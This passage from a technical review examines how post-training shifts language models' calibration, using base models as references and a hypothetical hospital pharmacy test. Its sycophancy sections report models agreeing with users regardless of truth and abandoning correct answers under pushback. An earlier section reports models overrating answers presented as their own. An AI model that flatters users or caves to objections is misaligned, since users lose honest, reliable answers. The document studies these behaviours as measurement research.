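| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027. Most of the increase therefore comes from the changed weights, but the proportions vary by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the template and the training contributed about equally, and in the 70B version the template contributed more. In Qwen3 4B, the template made almost no difference. Comparing the first column with the last shows the total difference between the base model and what users get, but comparing the first two is a better test of the effect of training.

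The study never ran a base model with the template, so it can't show whether the template would make any model more confident or only a model trained to use it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) did test base models with and without the template. It measured the lead of a model's preferred answer over its second choice in log-odds, where a lead of 2 means that the preferred answer is about seven times as probable. The template changed the median lead of most base models by less than 0.5 and lowered that of the Llama 3.1 base model by up to 1.3. But it raised the lead of Mistral 7B Instruct from 5–8 to 14–16, and that of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by a few units. The other post-trained models changed little. The template thus seems to raise confidence mainly in certain models trained with it. However, these leads aren't calibration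 errors, because they don't depend on whether the preferred answer is right.

The effect of the template also depends on the confidence measure. In the six-model study, when confidence was measured with P(True) instead of letter probabilities, the template raised ECE in three models and lowered it in the other three.

### Who gave the answer

A chat template also marks who wrote each message, which matters when a tester asks a model to judge an answer. In another experiment on the same six models, the researchers presented each of an MMLU question's four options either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured the model's confidence in that option with P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

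Models were more confident in an option presented as their own, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. ECE was higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The bias also appeared on school arithmetic, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, confidence rose by 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

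The researchers call this an ownership bias, but their prompts differ in more than whose answer is being judged. In the percentage test, for example, the model's own answer appears in an earlier turn and the tester asks about "your answer", while the user's answer appears in the same message as the question and the tester asks about "the answer". Some of the difference could come from the wording or the extra turn. A drift comparison therefore needs to keep ownership, wording and turn structure constant. If the base model judges an answer in a plain document and the deployed model judges its own earlier reply, ownership bias may look like a general loss of calibration.

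### Wording, examples and temperature

Even with the format fixed, post-trained models may be more sensitive than base models to how a question is worded. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or spread over up to six paraphrases, and tested whether the answers varied more when the model was wrong. They call this calibration, but their metric, AUROC, measures discrimination.

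| AUROC | Base, one wording | Base, six wordings | Chat, one wording | Chat, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing barely helped the base model but clearly helped the chat model. The gap between them shrank from 0.083 to 0.045 on TriviaQA and from 0.097 to 0.048 on Natural Questions. About half of the apparent loss of discrimination disappeared when the same number of samples covered six wordings. The chat model's answers also differed more between wordings. This result comes from only one pair of old models, but it is a good reason to use several wordings and to give both models the same ones.

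Base models often need worked examples to give the right kind of answer, and Kadavath and colleagues' base models were poor at P(True) without them. Chat models usually don't need examples, but if only the base model gets them, they could account for some of the difference between the two. It is better to give both models the same examples in the same order, and to repeat the test without examples if deployed users won't supply any. The examples also shouldn't suggest a confidence level. If they all end with "Confidence: 90%", a base model may well repeat that figure regardless of whether its answers are likely to be correct.

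Temperature matters whenever confidence comes from sampling. For one-token answers, sampling at temperature T changes each probability pᵢ to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A tester who samples the base model at temperature 1 and the deployed model at its default of, say, 0.6 would find drift even if the two models were identical. Suppose both assign 60% probability to one answer and 20% to each of two others. At temperature 1, about 60% of samples will give the first answer. At 0.6, the setting that Cox and colleagues used for Llama 2, the share rises to 76%. If the tester takes this share as the model's confidence, and the model is right 60% of the time on such questions, it will appear perfectly calibrated at temperature 1 and overconfident by 16 points at 0.6.

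### What counts as an answer, and as confidence in it

A chat model might begin its reply with "Sure", in which case the probability of a letter as the first token is a poor measure of its answer. Yao and colleagues therefore ended every prompt with "Answer:", which they placed at the start of the assistant's reply in the chat format. They also checked whether the model went on to write the most probable letter. Nearly all checkpoints did so in at least 98.5% of cases, but on some tests the Mistral base model wrote no letter in up to 10% of cases.

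The specification should say how to treat the probability a model gives to anything other than an answer letter. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.24, the other three letters 0.06 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.70. Its confidence in "A" is 0.24 if the tester uses the raw probability and 0.80 if the tester rescales the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling is reasonable, but testers should also report the letters' total probability before rescaling, because post-training can raise it a great deal just by teaching the format. The specification should also say whether the model may reason before it answers, since reasoning first made even base models badly calibrated in the Apple experiments.

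Testers also have to decide whether to score only the option the model chooses or all four. Suppose a model gives its choice 0.97 and each other option 0.01, and is right 67% of the time. Scoring only its choices gives an ECE of 0.30. If the right answer is otherwise spread evenly, each of the other options is right 11% of the time, a gap of 0.10, so scoring all four gives an ECE of 0.15. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* says its letter-probability scores cover all four options, but the Brier score of 0.416 it reports for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B in its chat template probably covers only the chosen answer. The model's accuracy was 58%, and an average over four options can't exceed about 0.36 at that accuracy.

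### Do base models agree with the user?

A dispute about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the truth, shows most clearly why the prompt matters. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger models agreed with users more and that RLHF made little difference. Even models without RLHF agreed strongly. In a typical prompt, a "Human" says she is a language researcher who disagrees with a claim about her field, then asks the "Assistant" whether it agrees with the claim.

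In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) found this startling because a base model only continues a document, and nothing in this document shows that the Assistant shares the researcher's views. nostalgebraist put the questions about language research to OpenAI's base models. The original davinci gave the agreeable answer an average probability of 53.7%, and the newer davinci-002 gave it 53.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Only some of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

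Readers suggested several explanations for the discrepancy. Perez pointed out that his team had counted how often the agreeable answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist appeared to have averaged its probability. The two methods can give very different scores. A model that gives the agreeable answer a 55% probability every time scores 100% by Perez's method and 55% by nostalgebraist's. But when nostalgebraist recalculated the results, they hardly changed. Someone else noticed that Anthropic's prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding this raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%, which didn't explain the gap either. Perez also ruled out that his models had received other assistant training before RLHF. The two companies' models may have learned from different text, but nobody outside the companies could check.

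Newer tests on open models have not produced one answer either. Yang and colleagues reran the same kind of opinion questions and found that the base versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time. These models differ from OpenAI's, and at least OLMo 3's base model had seen instruction data in mid-training. The scoring also differed, because Yang and colleagues had another model judge written replies and excluded those without a clear position. Under this scoring, a base model that agrees in 43 of 100 replies, disagrees in 17 and takes no clear position in 40 gets 72%. Post-trained models take a clear position more often, so the filter could also leave the base and post-trained models with different sets of questions.

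Yao and colleagues argue that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviors with different origins. They tested 13 open checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. When a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, every base model moved toward B. Base models and their descendants also ranked sources in nearly the same order, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But even the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. So some of the apparent deference is a response to seeing the letter, and a test without this control would overstate how much models defer.

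The result was different when the model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers, while post-trained models gave theirs up more often. The post-trained models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly. On this evidence, a tester will find sycophancy in the base model if the user's claim comes before the question, but will conclude that post-training created it if the user objects after the answer.

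This explains part of the dispute, but base models don't always resist objections. Yang and colleagues found that the base models they tested abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers when challenged. The researchers used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, and judged the models' free-text replies. A base model might continue such an exchange as a debate that the better-argued side wins. Yao and colleagues also found that casting the OLMo 2 base model as "Assistant" in a plain-text dialogue changed whether it gave more weight to the user or to the professor.

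The same problem appears, without any social pressure, when chat models choose random numbers. If asked for a number from 1 to 10, they tend to give the same few numbers. But if a chat model is asked for 100 random digits and has already written ten, its probabilities for the next digit should be much more even, because the text now resembles the tables of random digits found online. This is an informal observation, not a measured result. Still, a tester who tried only the first prompt might conclude that post-training had destroyed an ability that the model still has.

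A baseline specification should include the full text of the prompt, with any names, roles and opening words of the reply. A result meant to describe the base model in general should hold in more than one kind of document.

### When the base model isn't available

Developers of commercial models often don't release the base model. In the sycophancy dispute, an OpenAI employee supplied the figure for GPT-4's base model (56.7% agreement). According to one reader, OpenAI had already removed code-davinci-002, the base model for GPT-3.5, from its own service. The ownership experiment shows a bias in the deployed GPT-5.2 but can't show whether post-training created it.

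Comparing a model with an earlier release of the same product can show whether an update changed anything, which may be all that a business using the model needs to know. But the comparison misses any change between pretraining and the earlier release. If both releases have an ECE of 0.20, there has been no drift between them, but the base model might have scored 0.05. The newer release may also come from a different base model, so any change could be due to pretraining. Providers also retire old versions, so testers should save every answer and its confidence while the version is still available.

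An open model can stand in for the closed one to show what a type of post-training can do and whether a testing method works, but it can't supply the closed model's missing number. In the six open models above, the total rise in ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.36, so any guess about a seventh would be very uncertain. Even models with the same base can differ considerably. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make Tülu 3 8B give way under pressure. Using its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for its behavior without pressure, while using a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. A stand-in with a different base and a different training recipe would probably be even less informative.

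The developer's own report is the only one of these substitutes that compares the right two models. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 show a change that no outsider could have measured. But outsiders can't repeat the test or try another prompt, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine recent releases they reviewed. A developer that doesn't release the base model could still publish the full specification and the model's confidence and correctness on every question. Outsiders could then recalculate the scores and test the deployed model in the same way, though they would still have to trust the developer's data.

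### A filled-in specification

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants to know whether post-training has made an imaginary open model, Heron 8B, overconfident about medicines. It tests the base and deployed models in both plain text and the chat template. It can then measure the effect of post-training by comparing the two models in plain text, and the effect of the template by comparing each model's results across the two formats.

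| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Baseline checkpoint | Heron 8B Base, final release, an average of three mid-training runs; file hash recorded |
| Second reference | Last Heron 8B checkpoint before mid-training, if it passes a comprehension check |
| Deployed model | Heron 8B Instruct, version 1.2, with the hospital's system message in the chat template |
| Questions | 2,000 four-option questions about medicines with stable answers, the same for every model; correct answers spread evenly over A to D |
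| Wording | Three paraphrases of each question, with results reported separately and averaged |
| Prompt format | Plain text and the Heron chat template, with the full text of both published; no system message in plain text or for the base model |
| Extra control | The deployed model in the chat template without the system message |
| Worked examples | The same five in the same order, placed before the question in both formats; a second run without examples |
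| Answer style | One letter after "Answer:", with no reasoning first |
| Temperature | 1; letter probabilities read directly, without sampling |
| Confidence | Probability of the most probable letter, after rescaling the four letters to add up to 1 |
| Missing answers | No exclusions; the total probability of the four letters reported for each model and format |
| Scores | Accuracy, mean confidence, smooth ECE, AUROC, and the Brier score with its three parts, all for the chosen answer only |

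## Scoring the deployed model's answers with its base model

The pharmacy's test needs an answer key, because calculating calibration error requires knowing which answers are right. Several recent methods don't need one. The deployed model answers a question, and the base model supplies a second estimate of how likely that answer is. Researchers developed these methods to correct overconfident models, and none proposed a measure of drift. But if the two estimates differ, post-training has changed something, so the difference might work as a warning.

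### Replacing one confidence with another

BaseCal, by Tan and colleagues, comes in two versions. The simpler one, BaseCal-ReEval, has three steps:

1. The deployed model answers a question x with a text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T.
2. The base model processes the same question and the same answer, without writing anything itself. At each position, a program records the probability that the base model gives to the token the deployed model wrote.
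3. The average of these probabilities replaces the deployed model's confidence. The answer stays the same.

The two confidences use the same formula with different models:

deployed confidence = (1/T) × Σₜ P_deployed(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

base confidence = (1/T) × Σₜ P_base(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose an answer has three tokens. The deployed model gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, which average 0.98. The base model gives the same tokens 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.70. The BaseCal-ReEval confidence is therefore 0.70, which is 0.28 lower than the deployed model's. If answers like this one are right 70% of the time, the deployed model is overconfident by 28 percentage points.

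ReEval has to run the base model on every answer. The second version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids this by working with hidden states. A model's final hidden state is the list of numbers from which its output layer calculates the probabilities of the next token. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same questions and answers, recorded their final hidden states at each token, and trained a linear map to turn the deployed model's state h into the base model's:

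estimated base state = W × h + b

W is a grid of adjustable numbers and b is a list of adjustable numbers. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimated state and the real one, so it requires questions but not their correct answers. The program then passes the deployed model's state through the map and the base model's output layer to estimate the base model's probabilities. These estimates were nearly as well calibrated as the real probabilities, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.186 compared with 0.164 for ReEval. A map trained on one set of questions also worked about as well on others.

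Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely erase the information needed for calibration. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that the internal direction separating true from false statements survives post-training. But the linear map has millions of parameters and is trained to imitate a better calibrated model, so part of its success may come from a general lowering of confidence. Replacing it with a small neural network had mixed effects, cutting the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on TriviaQA from 0.139 to 0.050 but raising that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.039 to 0.153. ReEval is the safer choice for measuring drift, because any error in the map would look like a difference between the two models.

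### Good on trivia, poor on search queries

Tan and colleagues tested three post-trained models on five sets of questions. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, and WebQuestions is similar. Crowdworkers wrote the SQuAD questions about Wikipedia passages, but the prompts in this test did not include the passages. The table shows each model's ECE with its own confidence, then its ECE when ReEval used the base model's confidence instead.

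| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Olmo 2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 → 0.031 | 0.341 → 0.112 | 0.212 → 0.027 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 → 0.246 | 0.556 → 0.316 | 0.440 → 0.230 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 → 0.187 | 0.449 → 0.198 | 0.364 → 0.159 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 → 0.296 | 0.601 → 0.322 | 0.446 → 0.213 |
| MMLU | 0.107 → 0.038 | 0.257 → 0.039 | 0.247 → 0.047 |

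The base model's confidence was better calibrated than the deployed model's in all 15 cases, and using it cut the calibration error by more than half on average. It was good enough to serve as a standard on TriviaQA and MMLU, at least for Llama and Olmo, but not on Natural Questions. There, its ECE on Llama's answers was 0.246, which means its confidence was typically about 25 points away from how often the answers were right. A tester who treated that confidence as correct would have missed more than half of the deployed model's error. Better calibration on these answers was possible, since a single temperature chosen with an answer key brought the ECE down to 0.046.

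One possible reason is that, for an answer of several tokens, the average token probability is higher than the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. The Apple group's argument that base models should be calibrated concerns the total probability of all answers with the same meaning, so it doesn't cover the average. On MMLU the answer is a single letter, so the two figures are equal, and the base model's ECE was below 0.05 in all three families. However, many TriviaQA answers also have several tokens, and the average worked well on them. Perhaps the average is close to the accuracy on easier questions and too high on harder ones, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

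They also left reasoning models for later work. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reports that confidence derived from a base model was poorly calibrated in its tests of such models. This is unsurprising, because if a chain of thought ends with "so the total is 42", almost any model that reads it will give "42" a high probability as the final answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Averaging over the whole chain doesn't help much, because most of its tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right.

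### Matching confidence only where the models agree

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, had earlier developed a method for multiple-choice questions called DACA, short for disagreement-aware confidence alignment. It keeps the deployed model's own probabilities but looks for a single temperature τ that brings them close to the base model's. On each question, the mismatch is the KL divergence

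Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ(τ))

where pᵢ is the base model's probability for option i and qᵢ(τ) is the deployed model's probability at temperature τ. DACA picks the τ with the lowest average mismatch, counting only the questions on which both models rank the same option first.

The comparison leaves out questions on which the two models disagree, because the base model's confidence there is in a different answer. Suppose they disagree on 30% of questions, where the deployed model is right 60% of the time and the base model 20%. Confidence averaging 20% on those questions would match the base model's accuracy but be 40 points too low for the deployed model's answers. Over the whole test, the deployed model would be scored as underconfident by 12 points, even if the base model were perfectly calibrated.

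Disagreements also distort the temperature. For example, the deployed model might give option A 87% and split the rest evenly among the other three, while the base model gives B 70% and each other option 10%. Temperature can flatten the deployed model's probabilities but can't change their order, so A can never fall below B. The closest match to the base model is 25% for every option, which requires an infinite temperature. Since all questions share one temperature, cases like this push it up and make the deployed model underconfident on questions where its confidence was already right.

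*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later refinement of DACA by a different group, shows that a finite temperature is best exactly when the average of the deployed model's logits (its raw scores for the options) is higher with the options weighted by the base model's probabilities than with them weighted equally. Luo, Wang and colleagues claim that an infinite temperature is best whenever the base model gives the deployed model's answer less than an even share of the probability. This is too strong, because that can be true when both models rule out C and D and the deployed model only slightly prefers A to B. An infinite temperature would then be a bad match, because it would raise C and D to 25% each.

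DACA worked well as a correction. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, it lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature chosen with an answer key did slightly worse, at 0.097, but it was fitted to only a few labeled questions per subject. DACA also worked on GPT-4o, whose base model isn't public, when Luo, Wang and colleagues used base models from other developers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B as the reference and to about 0.08 with a Qwen or a Llama model. DACA can therefore improve GPT-4o's confidence scores, but a successful correction isn't evidence of drift from the deployed model's own base, because comparing GPT-4o with a Google model can't reveal what OpenAI's post-training changed.

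### What agreement leaves out

Restricting the comparison to shared answers creates another problem, because agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a calibrated base model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 100 questions, and 70 of them are right. If the deployed model gives the same answer on 63 of those 70 questions and on 15 of the other 30, the models share 78 answers, of which 63 (81%) are right. The base model is therefore underconfident by 11 points on the shared answers, although it is calibrated overall. A deployed model with 81% confidence in the shared answers would be calibrated on them but would appear overconfident compared with its base.

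The restriction also discards a lot of data. In Luo, Lin and colleagues' tests, the median disagreement rate between a base model and its descendant was 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. When they gradually added the disagreements back, calibration improved until about half were included, then got worse. So at least some disagreements carry useful information.

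Their solution is to weight each disagreement by how seriously the base model considered the deployed model's answer. The main part of the weight is

support = base probability of the deployed model's answer / base probability of the base model's own answer

If the deployed model answers A, and the base model gives A 40% and B 45%, the support is 0.89 and the question counts almost fully. If the base model instead gives A 3% and B 90%, the support is 0.03. The researchers multiply this support by the average support from other base models of similar size. The resulting temperatures lowered the average ECE from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051 on MedMCQA, and from 0.078 to 0.057 on MathQA.

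Support could also be useful in a drift report, though Luo, Lin and colleagues don't suggest this. When the two models disagree and support is 0.89, post-training may only have changed the order of two answers that the base model rated almost equally. A support of 0.03 means that the deployed model now prefers an answer that its base model rated very unlikely.

### Two kinds of drift inside the model

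*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* looks for the source of these differences in the models' layers. Its method, Dual-Align, applies each model's output layer to the internal activity at every earlier layer, which gives the probabilities the model would assign to A, B, C and D if it stopped there. It then measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are at each layer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1.

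They compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version on MMLU. When the two models chose the same answer, they stayed close through all the layers, and the main difference was the higher final confidence of the instruction-tuned model. The researchers call this confidence drift. When the models chose different answers, the early layers still matched, but the divergence rose sharply at one intermediate layer. They call this process drift, and they call the layer with the largest rise the peak divergence layer:

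peak divergence layer = the layer l with the largest d(l) − d(l − 1)

where d(l) is the divergence at layer l.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers grouped the questions, because if two models end with different answers, their probabilities must separate somewhere. The comparison also shows that they separate late and suddenly. Neither term refers to the correct answer. A deployed model whose confidence and accuracy both rise by ten points has confidence drift in this sense, but its calibration may be as good as before.

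On questions with process drift, Dual-Align compares how each model's support for its answer develops in the remaining layers. Let v(l) be the logit of the model's chosen answer at layer l. The method turns these logits into weights that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, which is high when the weights are even:

q(l) = exp(v(l)) / Σⱼ exp(v(j))

stability entropy = −Σₗ q(l) × log q(l)

Both sums run from the peak divergence layer to the last layer. Post-trained models often combined extreme confidence with very low entropy. Low entropy means that support for the answer is concentrated in one or two layers, or that few layers remain after the models separate. The researchers instead interpret it as a sign that a model settles on an answer early and then holds it with uniform confidence, but under their formula uniform confidence gives high entropy. If the logit is 10 at each of four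 layers, the weights are equal and the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four layers. If the logit climbs from 10 to 12, 14 and then 20, the entropy is only 0.02. The measure may still help with calibration, but it isn't good evidence that post-trained models settle on answers too early.

Dual-Align sets a single temperature so that both the final probabilities and the stability entropy resemble the base model's. It gives the entropy more weight when the jump at the peak divergence layer is larger. The table shows the resulting ECE.

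| Model and questions | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature chosen with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MedMCQA | 0.269 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MedMCQA | 0.371 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.069 |

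Dual-Align beat DACA every time, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. For Gemma 3 27B on MedMCQA, Luo, Lin and colleagues obtained an ECE of 0.039 with DACA, compared with 0.269 for DACA and 0.129 for Dual-Align in this table. Prompts and data splits can differ between studies, but a discrepancy this large suggests that DACA was not working properly in one of them.

The evidence that the peak divergence layer matters is also weak. When Dual-Align always started from the layer three quarters of the way through the Llama model, the ECE on MMLU was 0.028. Finding the layer separately for each question gave 0.024 in that experiment and 0.029 in the main one. The more useful part of Dual-Align for measuring drift is that it separates questions on which the models agree from questions on which they don't.

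### The gap as a warning without an answer key

A tester who only wants to know whether post-training has made a model overconfident could skip the correction and look at the gap between the two confidences. This use is an inference from methods built for recalibration, and nobody appears to have validated it. Averaged over the deployed model's answers, the relationship is

deployed confidence − accuracy = (deployed confidence − base confidence) + (base confidence − accuracy)

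The left side is the deployed model's overconfidence. The first bracket on the right is the gap, which can be measured without an answer key. The second is the base model's error in scoring these answers, which can't be measured without one. The gap equals the overconfidence only if that error is zero.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest how well this might work. If both confidences were consistently too high, each ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so Llama's average gap between the two was about 0.14 on TriviaQA and 0.21 on Natural Questions, while its overconfidence was 0.17 and 0.45. The gap would have revealed a problem on both datasets, but it would have made the problem look only a little worse on Natural Questions. It seems better suited to detecting a change than to measuring its size.

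Three cases show where even that can fail.

**Unfamiliar chat wording.** Suppose the deployed model replies, "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra." The base model may give "Canberra" just as high a probability but give "Great" only 0.01, because few documents answer a question that way. The gap between the two models' probabilities then reflects conversational style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that post-training changes the top-ranked token at only a small share of positions, mostly for stylistic tokens such as transitions and safety disclaimers. The effect is largest early in the answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found that much of the shift from supervised fine-tuning concerns what to say and how to present it. Tan and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for brief answers and giving five examples, so their results don't show how ReEval would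 perform on ordinary chat replies.

Long replies can also hide a real gap. If the three tokens in the earlier example, which have an average gap of 0.28, appear in a 30-token reply and the gap on the other 27 tokens is zero, the average for the whole reply is only 0.028. Scoring only the tokens that state the answer deals with both problems, if the tester can identify those tokens reliably. Style can still affect the score, because the base model reads the reply's opening words before it reaches the answer.

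**Knowledge gained in post-training.** If the deployed model has learned about a medicine approved after pretraining ended, it may name the right dose with 95% confidence while its base model gives that dose a probability of 10%. The gap of 0.85 reflects an improvement, since the deployed model is right and well calibrated. A correction such as ReEval would wrongly lower the reported confidence in this correct answer to 10%.

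Changes in wording and new knowledge are hard to tell apart from overconfidence because all three tend to appear where the base model is uncertain. *Nudging* (2024) compared three base models with their aligned versions and found that each pair disagreed on the next token more often when the base model was uncertain. Post-training also has the most room in those cases to teach the model something, or to make it sound sure without teaching it anything.

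Comparing the models only where they give the same answer, as DACA does, removes the most obvious false alarms but not all of them. If the base model already ranked the right dose first with 40% confidence, and post-training raised this to 95% by teaching the fact, the models agree on the answer but their confidence still differs by 0.55.

Comparing a deployed model with its base model can miss errors that both share. Asked which planet is the hottest, a base model might say Mercury with 93% confidence and its descendant might say the same with 97%. The gap is only 0.04, even though the correct answer is Venus. This small gap is correct as a measure of drift, because the mistake dates from pretraining and post-training hardly changed it, but testers can't use it to check whether users can trust the deployed model's confidence. Adding other base models as references, as SupportCal does, may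 catch some of these errors, but models trained on much of the same internet text probably share many popular mistakes.

The gap is also less informative when a tester compares two releases of the same product. If both releases come from the same base model and give the same answer, the base confidence is the same for both, so any change in the gap is just the change in the deployed model's own confidence, which the tester could compare directly. The base model adds information only when the answer has changed, and in those cases it is hardest to tell whether a low base confidence reflects a new mistake or a new fact.

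For the pharmacy, the gap would be most useful for choosing which answers to check. The pharmacy could run Heron 8B on thousands of unlabeled questions about medicines, score only the short answers, and have a pharmacist look up the ones with the largest gaps. The pharmacist would also need to check some answers chosen at random, because checking only the largest gaps can't reveal errors that both models make. With 200 random answers, the pharmacy could estimate accuracy to within about seven percentage points, and then see whether the base model's confidence in answers like these is close to their accuracy.

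## Counting changed answers and measuring the distance between models

Once the pharmacist has looked up the right answers to a set of questions, the pharmacy can compare the two models one question at a time. Overall accuracy can hide most of what changed. Suppose the base model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the deployed model gets 720. That looks like a small improvement, but it could come from the following changes:

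| | Deployed model right | Deployed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Base model wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The deployed model has lost 100 right answers and gained 120, so 220 answers have changed between right and wrong, though the net gain is only 20. If most of the lost answers concern children's doses, the deployed model is worse for a children's ward even though its overall score is higher.

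Researchers who shrink models so that they need fewer resources to run have the same problem. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a decision-making model can get, credits Dutta and colleagues with the term "flips" for answers that change while overall accuracy stays the same.

### Forgetting, gains and lucky guesses

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of count to post-training. It defines forgetting as the share of all questions that a model got right before a training stage and wrong after it, and backward transfer, or gain, as the share that went from wrong to right. In the example, forgetting is 10% and gain is 12%.

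Some of these changes are just luck, because a model can guess right on a multiple-choice question one day and wrong the next. The researchers assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a, its lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. With four options, the base model's 300 wrong answers imply 100 lucky ones, so it really knew only 600 answers. The forgetting to expect from chance is the share of lucky guesses before training times the share of wrong answers after it:

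chance forgetting = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

This comes to 0.10 × 0.28, or 2.8%. The correction for gain is the same size, which leaves 7.2% forgetting and 9.2% gain. (The paper's own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70% with four options, puts adjusted forgetting at about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

The formula probably subtracts too little for guessing. It treats a lucky guess before training as unrelated to whether the model is wrong afterward, but a model that guesses at a question before training will often guess at it again afterward. Suppose training changes nothing, and the model always answers 600 questions correctly and guesses afresh at the other 400 each time. It guesses 100 of them right the first time and misses 75 of those the second time. The formula subtracts only 30 of the 75, so it gives a forgetting rate of 4.5% when the true rate is zero.

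Real models don't guess entirely afresh each time. Harmon and colleagues also checked their results with a stricter count, running each test at least three times and counting only questions on which pairs of runs agreed, both before and after training. The overall pattern stayed the same, so guessing doesn't seem to explain the main findings. However, an adjusted figure of 3% or 4% is weak evidence that a model has lost anything.

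### What changed in each kind of training

The study covers nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 subtests. The table shows the range of adjusted totals for each kind of training.

| Training | Forgetting | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training, starting from a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
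| Reasoning training on little data, starting from an instruction-tuned model | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training on much data, starting from an instruction-tuned model | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Forgetting and gain often nearly cancel. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 14B forgot 8.0% of the questions and gained 8.9%, so the average reflects almost none of the change. The balance also depends on the subject. Llama 3.1 8B forgot 5.9% and gained 15.1% in science and technology, but it forgot 25.3% and gained 3.9% in the category labeled culture. That category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so its results are weak evidence about culture in general.

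Among models trained for reasoning from a base model, Qwen2.5 Math 7B Instruct had the worst figure. Without it, forgetting in that group was at most 9.3% and gain at least 10.0%. Among the models trained on large amounts of data, those trained only on mathematics or code forgot the most. OpenMath2 8B, which was trained on mathematics, forgot 28.8%. The researchers found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and concluded that the mix of training data matters more.

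A model can start failing a question without having lost the knowledge needed to answer it. Some models trained on code put their answer inside a program, where the scoring software couldn't find it, and others gave a number when the test required a letter. Using another language model to extract the answers corrected some outliers but didn't change the overall trends.

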